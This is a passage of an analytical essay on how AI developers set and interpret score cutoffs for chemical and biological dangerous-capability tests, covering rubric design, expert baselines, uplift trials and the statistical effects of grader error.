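with a minus sign when missing a workable plan is the costlier mistake, and a plus sign when a false alarm is. For $R = 10$, the cutoffs are 0.54 and 0.76. A developer could use 0.54 for ruling a capability out and 0.76 for ruling it in, and send everything in between for more testing. These invented inputs happen to give numbers near Anthropic's, but the method shows how a three-zone rule could rest on data and on an explicit judgement about costs.

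Borderline regression comes from clinical exams, where an examiner watches a medical student with a patient. The examiner fills in a checklist and separately gives an overall rating, such as fail, borderline or pass. The exam board fits a straight line through the checklist scores plotted against the ratings, and sets the pass mark at the score where the line meets "borderline".

This method is probably the best match for rubric-graded model tests, and it would take little extra work. Anthropic's experts already rate the feasibility of whole plans from 0 to 3, though for tasks other than the virology ones. If specialists also gave overall ratings to a sample of virology answers, Anthropic could fit a line relating checklist scores to those ratings and use it to set a cutoff. If the line were nearly flat, unworkable answers would be scoring about as well as workable ones, and no cutoff would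 help.

No AI developer is known to have documented any of these methods for a dangerous-capability test.

### The same cutoff on a different checklist

A cutoff also means nothing without the checklist behind it. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) built 12 artificial cloud-computing environments with planted security weaknesses. They had 72 reports on these environments, 24 correct and 48 with one flaw each. A language model judged each report against a checklist, and a report passed only if it met every item.

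The hand-written checklists had six items per environment. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote another set with twelve items each, working from an inventory of the environment. Across three judge models, the hand-written checklists passed 95.8% to 100% of the correct reports and the generated ones passed 0% to 4.2%. Both sets caught every flawed report under the study's default judge. The generated checklists mostly failed correct reports for leaving out things the task never asked for, such as advice on fixing a weakness.

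The hand-written items had an advantage because their author wrote them with the planted weaknesses in mind. But a similar effect appeared on answers that human annotators had labelled as faithful to their sources. A judge giving one overall verdict passed 81% of those answers, while a checklist of ten generic items passed 41%.

A fractional cutoff has the same weakness as requiring every item, though in a less extreme form. A correct answer that misses three irrelevant items out of twelve scores 0.75, which is below a cutoff of 0.80. The same answer could score 1 on a checklist without those items. On a dangerous-capability test, the irrelevant items would make a model look safer than it is.

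Asgari and colleagues also varied the rule for turning the judge's answers into a verdict. Allowing one missed item raised the share of correct reports that passed a generated checklist from 5.6% to 69.4%, while three rounds of rewording by a model left it at 5.6%. When they tried a general 1-to-5 rating in which only a 5 passed, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56.2% and Opus 5.5 passed 79.2%. The pass rate at a fixed cutoff on an overall rating therefore depends heavily on which model does the grading.

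To find the items responsible, they used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. If an answer misses a set $F$ of items and fails as a result, each item in $F$ gets an equal share of the responsibility:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{|F|}$$

When a report misses three items, each item gets a third of the blame if the report is correct, or a third of the credit for catching it if the report is flawed. The split is the same for a fractional cutoff with equal weights, because the missed items are interchangeable. A developer with answers that experts consider good could use this to find which items keep those answers below 0.80.

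Developers who test many checkpoints should also be wary of revising the checklist between them. When Asgari and colleagues had a model review and revise the hand-written checklists, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. If a developer revised a checklist this way between two checkpoints but kept the cutoff at 0.80, a real gain in capability could look like a decline.

Ordinary validation can miss this when most of the test answers are bad. One generated checklist passed only 5.6% of correct reports, yet its verdicts would be 89% accurate on a test set in which 90% of reports are flawed. A biosecurity team will probably have many more bad answers than good ones for testing its rubric, so it should report the pass rates for good and bad answers separately.

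### Stating the cutoff before the test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, developed with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. For full credit, a developer must state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, briefly justify those ranges, and disclose whether it set them before or after running the test. Under a separate criterion, the developer reports what results would have changed its overall conclusion and whether it registered that interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible outsider.

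For tests without a human baseline, McCaslin and colleagues accept cutoffs set by a panel of experts. In their invented example, eight biosecurity specialists use a modified Delphi process, giving estimates over several rounds and revising them after seeing the group's answers. They agree that scores of 45% to 65% suggest a moderately concerning capability and higher scores a highly concerning one. Examination boards do something similar, but a panel that picks one number for the whole test skips the item-by-item estimates that would let others check its reasoning.

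Anthropic's May 2025 card would earn only partial credit for the virology tasks because it gives the score ranges without explaining the choice of 0.50 or 0.80. The 2026 cards have less to justify. Under the standard, a developer can get full credit without score ranges if it states that a test contributes little to its safety assessment, but calling a score "notable" doesn't make clear whether that is the case.

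Fixing a cutoff in advance shouldn't stop a developer from correcting a broken test. Anthropic found that models could score very highly on some of the computational biology tasks by looking up published results or recalling them from training, so high scores were weak evidence that the models could analyse something new. McCaslin and colleagues let developers change a registered interpretation as long as they acknowledge the change. If changes could go unacknowledged, a developer could look at the first few checkpoints' scores and then set the cutoff just above where the trend seems to be heading.

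## Cutoffs based on human performance

A cutoff of 0.80 means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the test is, but human scores make it easier to interpret. An expert baseline is the set of scores that human specialists get on the same tasks under the same grading. A developer who uses one as a cutoff can at least say that a model that crosses it did better than those specialists.

Anthropic compares a model's knowledge with that of experts, but its usefulness with that of the internet, the easiest alternative for someone without the model. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. A model that knows less than a virologist may still greatly help a novice, who couldn't have found most of the information alone.

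### The average expert

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is the clearest example of a cutoff set at the expert average, although it doesn't use checklists. Each of its 322 questions about laboratory problems comes with four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a 2025 review by Ho and Berg for the research group Epoch AI, points out that these experts had internet access and answered questions only in their own sub-areas.

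An average of 22% is better than it sounds, because an answer counts only if the respondent judges every statement correctly. A virologist who judges each of six statements correctly 80% of the time would get all six right only 26% of the time ($0.8^6$), if the judgements are independent. Someone ticking at random would do so less than 2% of the time.

Anthropic treats a score at or above the expert average as notable. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the cutoff is 31%, an estimate of the 80th percentile of the same 36 people. SecureBio reported 30.8% for the 78th percentile, which also allows a rough estimate of how much the experts differed. In a bell-shaped distribution, the 78th percentile is 0.77 standard deviations above the mean, so

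$$\sigma \approx \frac{30.8 - 22.1}{0.77} \approx 11 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{standard error of the mean} \approx \frac{11}{\sqrt{36}} \approx 1.9 \text{ points}$$

The true average for virologists like these is therefore probably between 18% and 26%. That uncertainty no longer matters for the latest models, since Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 56%. But a model that scored 27% would have crossed Anthropic's cutoff and not OpenAI's.

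### The share of questions on which a model matches experts

In its May 2025 card, Anthropic used a different comparison for 33 questions that Deloitte staff had written about biological weapons. Three groups had answered them in the summer of 2024: novices with science or engineering degrees, people with degrees in the field, and experts with doctorates in it. Outside specialists graded the answers by hand, with a separate rubric for each question. To reach the cutoff, a model had to match or exceed expert performance on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each did so on 17, and two earlier Claude models had done so on 18.

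Anthropic described a score of 17 out of 33 as well below the threshold of concern, but it may not be below what an expert would score. If "expert performance" means the experts' average on each question, a typical expert would beat that average on about half the questions and so score 16 or 17. Someone with even odds on each question would reach the cutoff of 27 about once in 6,000 attempts, so a model had to beat experts consistently to reach it. A cutoff that high suits a test for ruling a capability in, but Anthropic wrote that it had prioritised tests for ruling capabilities out.

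Counting wins stops a few very high scores from dominating the result, but it ignores the size of each win or loss. A model could narrowly beat the experts on 27 minor questions, fail badly on the six that matter most, and still cross the cutoff. Anthropic's cutoff also includes ties, but the card reports 17 questions answered "better than experts", which might leave ties out. Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable because people had done the grading. The drop from 18 to 17 could easily be due to chance.

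### A percentile of a skilled population

For one of its tests of CB-2, the capability threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic had scores from 57 people at the top of the US labour market for machine learning in biology. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, gave them a harmless design problem. Each person received measurements for some RNA sequences, predicted the measurements for others, and proposed new sequences to score as high as possible. The data are unpublished, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Dyno graded the people and the models with the same rubric, which measured how well the predictions ranked the sequences and how good the best design was.

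Anthropic set two benchmarks. A model passes the first if its mean score over eight attempts exceeds the 75th percentile of the human participants, and the second if its mean exceeds the top participant's score. Claude Mythos 5.1 passed the first on both measures. Its prediction score exceeded the 90th percentile, and one of its eight runs beat the top participant on prediction. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in that labour market, which seems slightly generous because only one run is known to have beaten the top participant. Claude Mythos Preview had already passed the first benchmark, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the April 2026 system card.

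A percentile is a more stable cutoff than the best score in a group. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 57 people will be about 2.3 standard deviations above average, and the best of 200 about 2.7. Recruiting more people therefore raises the best score even if the added people are no more skilled, while the 75th percentile stays at about 0.67 standard deviations above average.

A human baseline also makes a test harder to improve. Anthropic found that two other measures, prediction on the top 5% of sequences and the median quality of the designs, separated recent models better. It reports both but kept its benchmarks on the old measures, partly for parity with how Dyno had motivated and evaluated the human participants. Similarly, developers of checklist tests who revise a rubric have to regrade the human answers too, and if they change the tasks, they have to recruit people again.

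### Uplift over people without the model

Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who don't. In July 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven companies that had reported one for its models. This was the weapon-planning trial with cutoffs of 2.8 for acceptable risk and 5 for significant additional risk. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. If $\bar S_m$ is the average rubric score with the model and $\bar S_c$ the control group's average, uplift is

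$$U = \frac{\bar S_m}{\bar S_c}$$

For Opus 4 this is 63/25, or 2.52, which Anthropic published as 2.53, presumably from unrounded scores. With the control group's average of 25%, the possible results look like this:

| Average score with the model | Uplift | |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 1.7 | Sonnet 4 |
| 63% | 2.5 | Opus 4 |
| 70% | 2.8 | lower cutoff |
| 100% | 4.0 | perfect plans |
| 125% | 5.0 | upper cutoff |

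The ratio cannot exceed $1/\bar S_c$, so a cutoff of 5 is reachable only if the control group averages 20% or less. Ho and Berg noticed this in June 2025 and wondered whether the scale went above 100%. Anthropic also gave an alternative cutoff, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. Ho and Berg suggest that it might be the gain divided by the assisted group's score, which equals $1 - 1/U$. In that case, a raw uplift of 0.8 is equivalent to a ratio of 5. If it is the difference between the groups' averages, the assisted group would have to average 105%. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* quotes the cutoff for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 as an average score of 80% in the assisted group. With this control group, that would be an uplift of 3.2, which a model could have reached.

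The small groups made the ratio very uncertain. Anthropic reported the averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If the ± values are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. If they already mark 95% intervals, the uncertainty is larger. If one control participant had scored 23 points lower, the ratio would have reached 2.8 without any change in Opus 4's behavior. Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as safely below the cutoff.

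The rubric affects the ratio too. Deloitte updated its rubric between rounds, and Anthropic restated Sonnet 3.7's uplift as 1.53 so that readers could compare it with the new models' uplift. A ratio is especially sensitive to easy items. Suppose the rubric has 100 points and everyone earns the same 10 of them. Dropping those points leaves the control group with 15 out of 90 and the Opus 4 group with 53 out of 90, so the ratio rises from 2.5 to 3.5. Adding 10 more points that everyone earns to the original rubric lowers the ratio to 2.1. Only the version without the easy points crosses the 2.8 cutoff, even though the plans are identical in every case.

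A better-prepared control group further lowers the maximum possible uplift ratio. In Anthropic's April 2026 trials, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.37 with only the internet and 0.64 with a model, a ratio of 1.7. Perfect protocols would have given a ratio of only 2.7, so no model could reach the 2.8 cutoff with such a control group. The internet also changes. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it measured success relative to the tools available in 2023, but a control group recruited today searches a web with far more AI-written material. That could raise control scores and reduce the measured uplift of an equally capable model.

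The CB-1 threshold describes significant help for people with basic training, and uplift is probably the closest of these measures to that. But measuring uplift requires new participants for each checkpoint, and Sonnet 4's uplift figure of 1.70 came from an earlier snapshot that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model. An expert baseline can be reused for every checkpoint once the experts have taken the test.

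### Current baselines for written answers

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publish baselines for biology and chemistry tests with written answers. These are the closest published equivalents to an expert baseline on a checklist. The institute's figures come from its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

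| Test | Questions | Experts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, errors in published protocols | 108 | 19 | 54% (80th percentile) |
| OpenAI, errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 12 | 36.4% (80th percentile) |
| UK institute, biology | over 280 | number not given | 38% |
| UK institute, chemistry | over 280 | number not given | 48% |
| UK institute, biology troubleshooting | part of the biology set | number not given | 44% |
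| UK institute, chemistry troubleshooting | part of the chemistry set | number not given | 38% |
| UK institute, three image-based tasks | number not given | number not given | 42%, 48% and 64% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 41% on OpenAI's published protocols, below the experts, and 48% on the unpublished ones, above them. OpenAI also reports scores that count refusals as correct, as an upper limit on how many questions the model could have answered correctly. These scores were 45% and 63%, still below the experts on the published protocols and above them on the unpublished ones. On a third test, with 60 multiple-choice questions, counting refusals as correct raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the cutoff of 80%.

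The 80% on that test is a consensus baseline, meaning the score obtained by taking the most common expert answer to each question. Groups usually score higher than their individual members. If 15 experts each have an independent 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority is right about 79% of the time. A cutoff based on consensus therefore requires a model to perform closer to the level of a group of experts than that of a single expert.

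The UK institute reports model scores relative to its human baselines. The best models scored up to 60% higher than experts on the biology questions (about 61% in absolute terms) and almost 90% higher on troubleshooting (about 83%, if the 44% baseline applies). As with the uplift ratio, the baseline limits how high a relative score can go. On the image task, where the baseline is 64%, a perfect model would score only 56% higher than the experts.

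### Where baselines mislead

Twelve experts are too few to estimate an 80th percentile well. On average, only two or three will be in the top fifth of their profession, and there is a 7% chance that none will ($0.8^{12}$). With 19 experts the chance is 1.4%, and with VCT's 36 it is negligible. If a group has too few strong experts, the cutoff will be too low and models will pass it too early.

Testing specialists outside their speciality has the same effect. Suppose an expert scores 50% on the quarter of a test that covers their own field and 15% on the rest, for an average of 24%. A model that scores 30% on everything beats this expert overall, but would be a poor substitute in the expert's field. VCT avoids this by matching questions to each person's expertise. The UK institute's baseline groups included people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience, such as four or more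 years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that policy experience may know a great deal about biological risk but be weak on laboratory technique. A mismatch could also explain why OpenAI's experts did worse on the unpublished protocols, which came from several branches of biology, though those questions may simply be harder.

Giving a model a smaller budget than people can make it look worse. MCNAIR's September 2026 review of the Mythos 5.1 card examined the RNA task, on which people could spend two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). MCNAIR priced the tokens at $50 and a comparable scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Its own prices give a larger gap, since two to three hours of a scientist's time would cost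 $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens. The time limits, though, were nearly equal.

MCNAIR asked Anthropic to give the model a larger budget, show how scores change with more computation, or justify the current limit. That is a reasonable request even if the budgets were perfectly fair. Fairness matters when comparing a model with a job candidate, but the CB-2 threshold concerns what a well-resourced team could do, and such a team wouldn't stop at one million tokens. Anthropic also ran the task with 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. It couldn't compare those results with the human baseline because the participants had never seen earlier attempts. (MCNAIR still agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2.)

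On a checklist, experts can also lose points for leaving out what they consider obvious. Asked for the dye plan, an experienced chemist might write: "Standard curve at the dye's peak wavelength, dilute into range, correct for the dilution." This is a sound plan for anyone with laboratory training, but it doesn't mention zeroing the instrument or using at least four known solutions, so it scores 0.6, while a model that spells out everything scores 1. The UK institute notes that models take seconds to write a detailed protocol that takes an expert several hours, so experts with limited time are likely to write less. A tester could reduce this problem by telling the experts that a beginner will follow their plan, or by letting graders ask them what they meant.

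Some baselines are also old. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average on VCT by May 2025, and Anthropic still used that average as its benchmark in September 2026. In 2025, Anthropic called the test saturated because models had passed the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. Scores have since risen to nearly 60%, so they were right that models had room to improve. But a cutoff can't distinguish between new models if they all cross it.

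### What a score above the experts' shows

When a model beats experts on a checklist, its written answers meet more of the rubric's items than those particular experts' answers did under the conditions tested. That is good evidence that the model has much of the knowledge the checklist covers. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on biology benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous.

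This is broadly right, but a score below the experts' is less reassuring for CB-1. Opus 4 was far from the cutoff on the 33 questions, yet it more than doubled people's scores in the uplift trial. A model can help novices more than a search engine would without being a world-class adviser. The average person with a doctorate is therefore a poor baseline for CB-1, and for CB-2 as well. More relevant baselines are novices with the internet for CB-1 and, for CB-2, the few world-leading specialists whom a weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit.

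World-leading specialists are hard to recruit in useful numbers. In Anthropic's crop-protection exercise for Mythos 5.1, two teams with plant-disease specialists competed against three with general microbiologists, and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. Specialists still caught technical problems that the model missed. If all five teams were equally good, the two specialist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in ten, so even that result would have been weak evidence that specialists do better. Every team also had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how well specialists would have done alone.

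Laboratory checks make a written score more convincing. The UK institute grades protocols on a 10-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. To validate the scale, it had selected protocols tried in a laboratory. It found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as non-experts with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have. An odds ratio doesn't have the kind of upper limit that made Anthropic's cutoff unreachable, and this one counts feasible protocols instead of partial credit. It would not have worked in Anthropic's 2025 trial, where every participant's plan contained a critical failure.

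Evidence on whether people can carry out what they plan is mixed. The UK institute reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though motivation may explain both. In a randomised trial, access to mid-2025 models did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex laboratory procedures, although novices with access probably got further through the intermediate steps.

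OpenAI's response to its own baselines fits this evidence fairly well. With refusals counted as successes, GPT-6 Astra exceeded the cutoffs on three of the four tests for OpenAI's "High" level, and the company applied that level's safeguards as a precaution. It said further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

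## How errors by the grader shift the score

Graders sometimes credit checklist items that an answer doesn't meet and sometimes miss items that it does. These errors partly cancel out, but usually not exactly, and the difference shifts the total score.

### From wrong ticks to a wrong total

Let $s$ be the true share of items that a model's answers meet, $a$ the chance that the grader credits an unmet item, and $b$ the chance that it misses a met one. The expected score is

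$$s_{\text{obs}} = s(1-b) + (1-s)a$$

A developer who knows $a$ and $b$ can work backwards to the true score:

$$s = \frac{s_{\text{obs}} - a}{1-a-b}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.05$, it gives:

| Observed score | True score |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 1 |

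This grader overstates scores below 0.67 and understates scores above it. It can mistakenly credit many unmet items in a weak answer and miss many met items in a strong one. These errors cancel when the true score is $s = a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the share of unmet items it credits and $b$ is the share of met items it misses. With cutoffs like the ones Anthropic set for its virology tasks in 2025, a model's measured score would reach 0.50 slightly too early and 0.80 slightly too late. The grader also shrinks gains, so a true rise of 0.10 is measured as 0.085.

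Near a high cutoff, missed items matter more than wrongly credited ones. If the miss rate $b$ were 0.10 instead of 0.05, an observed score of 0.80 would correct to 0.875. If $b$ stayed at 0.05 and the false-credit rate $a$ doubled to 0.20, the same score would correct to 0.80.

Grader errors distort complete-answer scoring much more. If a grader misses 5% of met items and its mistakes are independent, it will pass a perfect ten-item answer only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$).

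### Measured error rates

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published error rates for several graders. The team, at the data company Scale AI, had a small language model answer 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They then compared each grader's verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models. Their error figures are shares of all items, so subtracting the missed items from the wrongly credited ones gives the net shift in an unweighted score, in percentage points:

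| Grader | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science | Missed, science | Net shift, science | Net shift, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8% | 5.7% | 3.5% | +2.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% | +7.2 | +6.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.8% | 13.0% | 2.2% | +10.8 | +4.8 |
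| GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | +15.4 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% | +29.5 | +36.1 |

All seven graders were too generous. GPT-4o-mini added 15 points on science but fewer than 4 on medicine, so a developer can't measure a grader's offset in one subject and assume it holds in another.

These shifts also depend on how good the answers were. Suppose the answers truly met 30% of the science items. GPT-4o-mini's error rates would then be $a = 0.198/0.70 = 0.28$ and $b = 0.044/0.30 = 0.15$. If those rates stayed the same for a model that met 80% of items, the grader would report about 74%, which is 6 points too low. The same grader can therefore overstate a weak model's score and understate a strong model's, and a developer who subtracted 15 points from the strong model's score would make the error worse.

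The reference was itself a panel of models. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared graders with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. The panel members and GPT-OSS-120B all scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, which the team considers similar to how well human graders agree with each other. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science. These scores suggest that 92% agreement with other models overstates how often a grader would agree with a specialist.

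The team also sorted about 53,000 wrongly credited items, collected while training models against two of these graders. The most common mistake, at 33%, was to credit an item with two requirements when the answer met only one. On the dye checklist, that would mean crediting "dilutes the drink if its reading is above the range of the known solutions" to a plan that dilutes every drink without checking the reading. In another 21% of cases, the grader credited an answer that was only on the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but each kind made up nearly the same share for both graders. Rubric writers could probably prevent some of these mistakes by splitting items that have two requirements, whichever grader they use.

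### Biology and chemistry tasks

RAND's automatic grader for biology protocols, which Persaud and colleagues described as reaching parity with human experts in preliminary checks, has since had a closer test. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five language models on 48 of the earlier study's questions, each with a checklist of 1 to 22 items. Three biologists with doctorates had already graded one answer to each question, and the team treated their average as correct. The mean absolute error is the average distance from that score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

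| Grader | Whole checklist in one call | One item per call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| People without biology training | 0.19 | not tested |

With the same checklist and the same answers, the worst grader's error was about twice the best grader's. Dev and colleagues recommend grading the whole checklist in one call, since it is cheap and did best with the larger models. Grading one item per call may be better for a series of checkpoints, because the five graders then had similar errors, so swapping one for another might change the scores less. With only 48 questions, though, that similarity could be due to chance.

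GPT-4.1's mean absolute error of 0.12 does not show whether its errors cancel out over the whole test or all go in the same direction. They could have shifted the average score by anything from 0 to 0.12, up or down. A shift of 0.12 could decide whether a model crosses a cutoff.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, did measure the direction. They tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse, with GPT-4o-mini as the main grader. Its "harm" score, from 0 to 100, rates how usable a model's answer would be. The "defence" score, also from 0 to 100, rates how well a model holds out against a persistent user over five rounds, so it measures refusal and not capability. Both scores add up four ratings of up to 25 points each instead of counting yes-or-no items. Three specialists independently graded 50 examples of each kind:

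| | Experts' average | GPT-4o-mini | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 42.0 | 60.4 | +18.4 |
| Defence | 58.7 | 82.5 | +23.8 |

The offset varied widely. The grader's median harm score was 32 points above the experts' on answers that most experts called safe, but only 2 points above on answers they called unsafe. On defence, the median gap was 4 points for safe conversations and 46 for unsafe ones, which earn low defence scores. On both scales, then, the grader overscored most where the true score was low, as the misclassification formula predicts for a grader that often gives undeserved credit and rarely fails to give credit that is due.

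The grader and the experts almost agreed near the top of the harm scale, which is fairly good news for a cutoff there. The defence result is more worrying because the grader overrated the models most in the conversations where they gave the most away.

Blank replies caused a separate problem. Three Claude models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of the defence turns, probably because a filter removed the text, and the scoring rules gave blanks nearly full marks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.6, but its score falls to 23.7 if its entirely blank conversations count as zero, which Jin and colleagues present as a worst case. Full marks make sense if the aim is to measure what users can get from the service. On a capability test, a blank reply should meet no items, but it will still earn credit on a checklist that rewards avoiding mistakes. Developers should count blanks separately on both kinds of test,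 because a blank reply makes a model look safe whether it earns full marks for defence or none for capability.

Human graders can also score consistently high or low. One of the three experts never used the top of the scale and averaged 36 on harm, while the others averaged 44 and 46. If that expert took over from one of the others halfway through a series, average scores would fall by 8 to 10 points. Anthropic had similar doubts about the scoring of its 33 human-graded questions.

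### Why high agreement can hide a large offset

A grader's agreement rate does not determine the net shift in the score, because mistakes that raise the score offset mistakes that lower it. With 90% agreement, the shift could be anything from −10 to +10 points. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the Scale AI panel about equally often on medical items, at 91.0% and 90.4%, but GPT-5-mini added 6.3 points to the score and GPT-OSS-20B added 0.5.

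Agreement can also be high when the grader isn't judging the answers at all. If a strong model meets 80% of the checklist items, a grader that ticks every item is right on 80% of them but reports a perfect score. Chance-corrected measures of agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, would be zero for this grader. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on testing AI agents had no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders, though the sample was hand-picked.

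Correlation does not detect a constant offset. If a grader added exactly 20 points to every answer, its scores would still correlate perfectly with the experts'. In the FUSE study, the rank correlation between GPT-4o-mini and the experts was 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. The study also used a form of intraclass correlation that counts differences in level, and this was only 0.51 for both. The experts' agreement with each other on this measure was 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm. Caban proposes minimums of 0.70 for intraclass correlation and 0.80 for a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, when scores decide whether a developer can release a system. These minimums are a matter of judgement, but GPT-4o-mini's 0.51 is well below the 0.70 proposed for intraclass correlation.

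A reliability figure describes the whole sample, so a grader with a good one could be accurate on very weak and very strong answers and still be 5 points off at 0.80.

### Why rankings survive and cutoffs don't

If the same error rates apply to every model, the observed score is a linear function of the true score. The line slopes upward as long as $a + b$ is below 1, so a better model still gets a higher expected score. But the cutoff is set outside the test and isn't adjusted for the grader's errors.

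In FUSE, the 12 models' average harm scores ranged from 69.3 to 78.0. After Jin and colleagues recalibrated the scores using the experts' marks, the range fell to 51.5 to 56.1, though the models' order stayed mostly the same (rank correlation 0.92). With a cutoff of 60, all 12 models would have crossed the threshold before recalibration and none after.

Rankings can also be wrong if a grader treats some models differently. GPT-4o-mini scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than five other graders did on average, but answers from other families only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. That is a difference of at least 5 points, when less than 9 points separated the first-ranked model from the last. A developer that uses one of its own models to grade another should check for this.

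An expert baseline partly protects against grader error, because if the same grader marks the experts' answers, any general leniency raises both scores. The protection is incomplete if the grader responds differently to human writing. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a tool for testing graders, was built in response to known problems that include a bias related to answer length and a model's preference for its own output. Experts tend to write less than models, so a grader that favours long answers could put a model above the baseline even if the content of their answers were equivalent.

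### Changing the grader partway through

Suppose a developer tests four checkpoints with a cutoff of 0.80. After the second, it switches to a cheaper grader. The old one has $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.05$, and the new one has $a = 0.30$ and $b = 0.02$:

| Checkpoint | True score | Old grader throughout | Switch after the second | New grader throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
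| 2 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The published score would jump by 0.08 between the second and third checkpoints and cross the 0.80 cutoff, although the model's true score rose by only 0.01 and stayed below 0.80. A reader of the chart might well conclude that a new capability had emerged.

The opposite switch is more dangerous. On the answers in the Scale AI comparison, replacing GPT-4o-mini with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B would lower the science score by about 12 points. If a developer made that change in the middle of training, it could cancel out a real gain of the same size, and the developer would see no change in the score.

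A grader's scores depend on its instructions as well as on the underlying model. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the wording of rating scales but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent instead of 5. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same summaries twice with the original numbering, 90% of its ratings matched. When it used the reversed numbering and its ratings were converted back, 65% matched those from the original scale. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. Yes-or-no items have no such scale to reverse, but the result is a good reason to avoid even cosmetic changes to the grading prompt between checkpoints.

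### Keeping a series comparable

The easiest precaution is to use the same grader for every checkpoint, with the exact model version, prompt and settings unchanged. That is harder when the grader belongs to another company, which can withdraw it. The FUSE study had to use two versions of Grok to grade the defence and harm answers because of availability. A developer can keep a downloadable model such as GPT-OSS-120B indefinitely.

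Using a panel of graders reduces the effect on the score of losing one. If one of three graders is replaced by one that scores 6 points higher, the panel's average rises by only 2 points. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a panel of language models with expert-written guidance to grade its long-form science tasks. A panel doesn't help with mistakes that all its members share, and the similar mix of errors in the Scale AI study suggests that many are shared.

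Using the same grader throughout keeps scores comparable with each other but doesn't remove the grader's offset from specialists' scores. To compare the scores with a cutoff, the developer needs specialists to grade a sample of the same answers. Most of that sample should have automatic scores near the cutoff, because the offset changes along the scale. In the FUSE data, subtracting the average harm offset of 18 points would badly underrate the most dangerous answers, on which the grader was nearly right.

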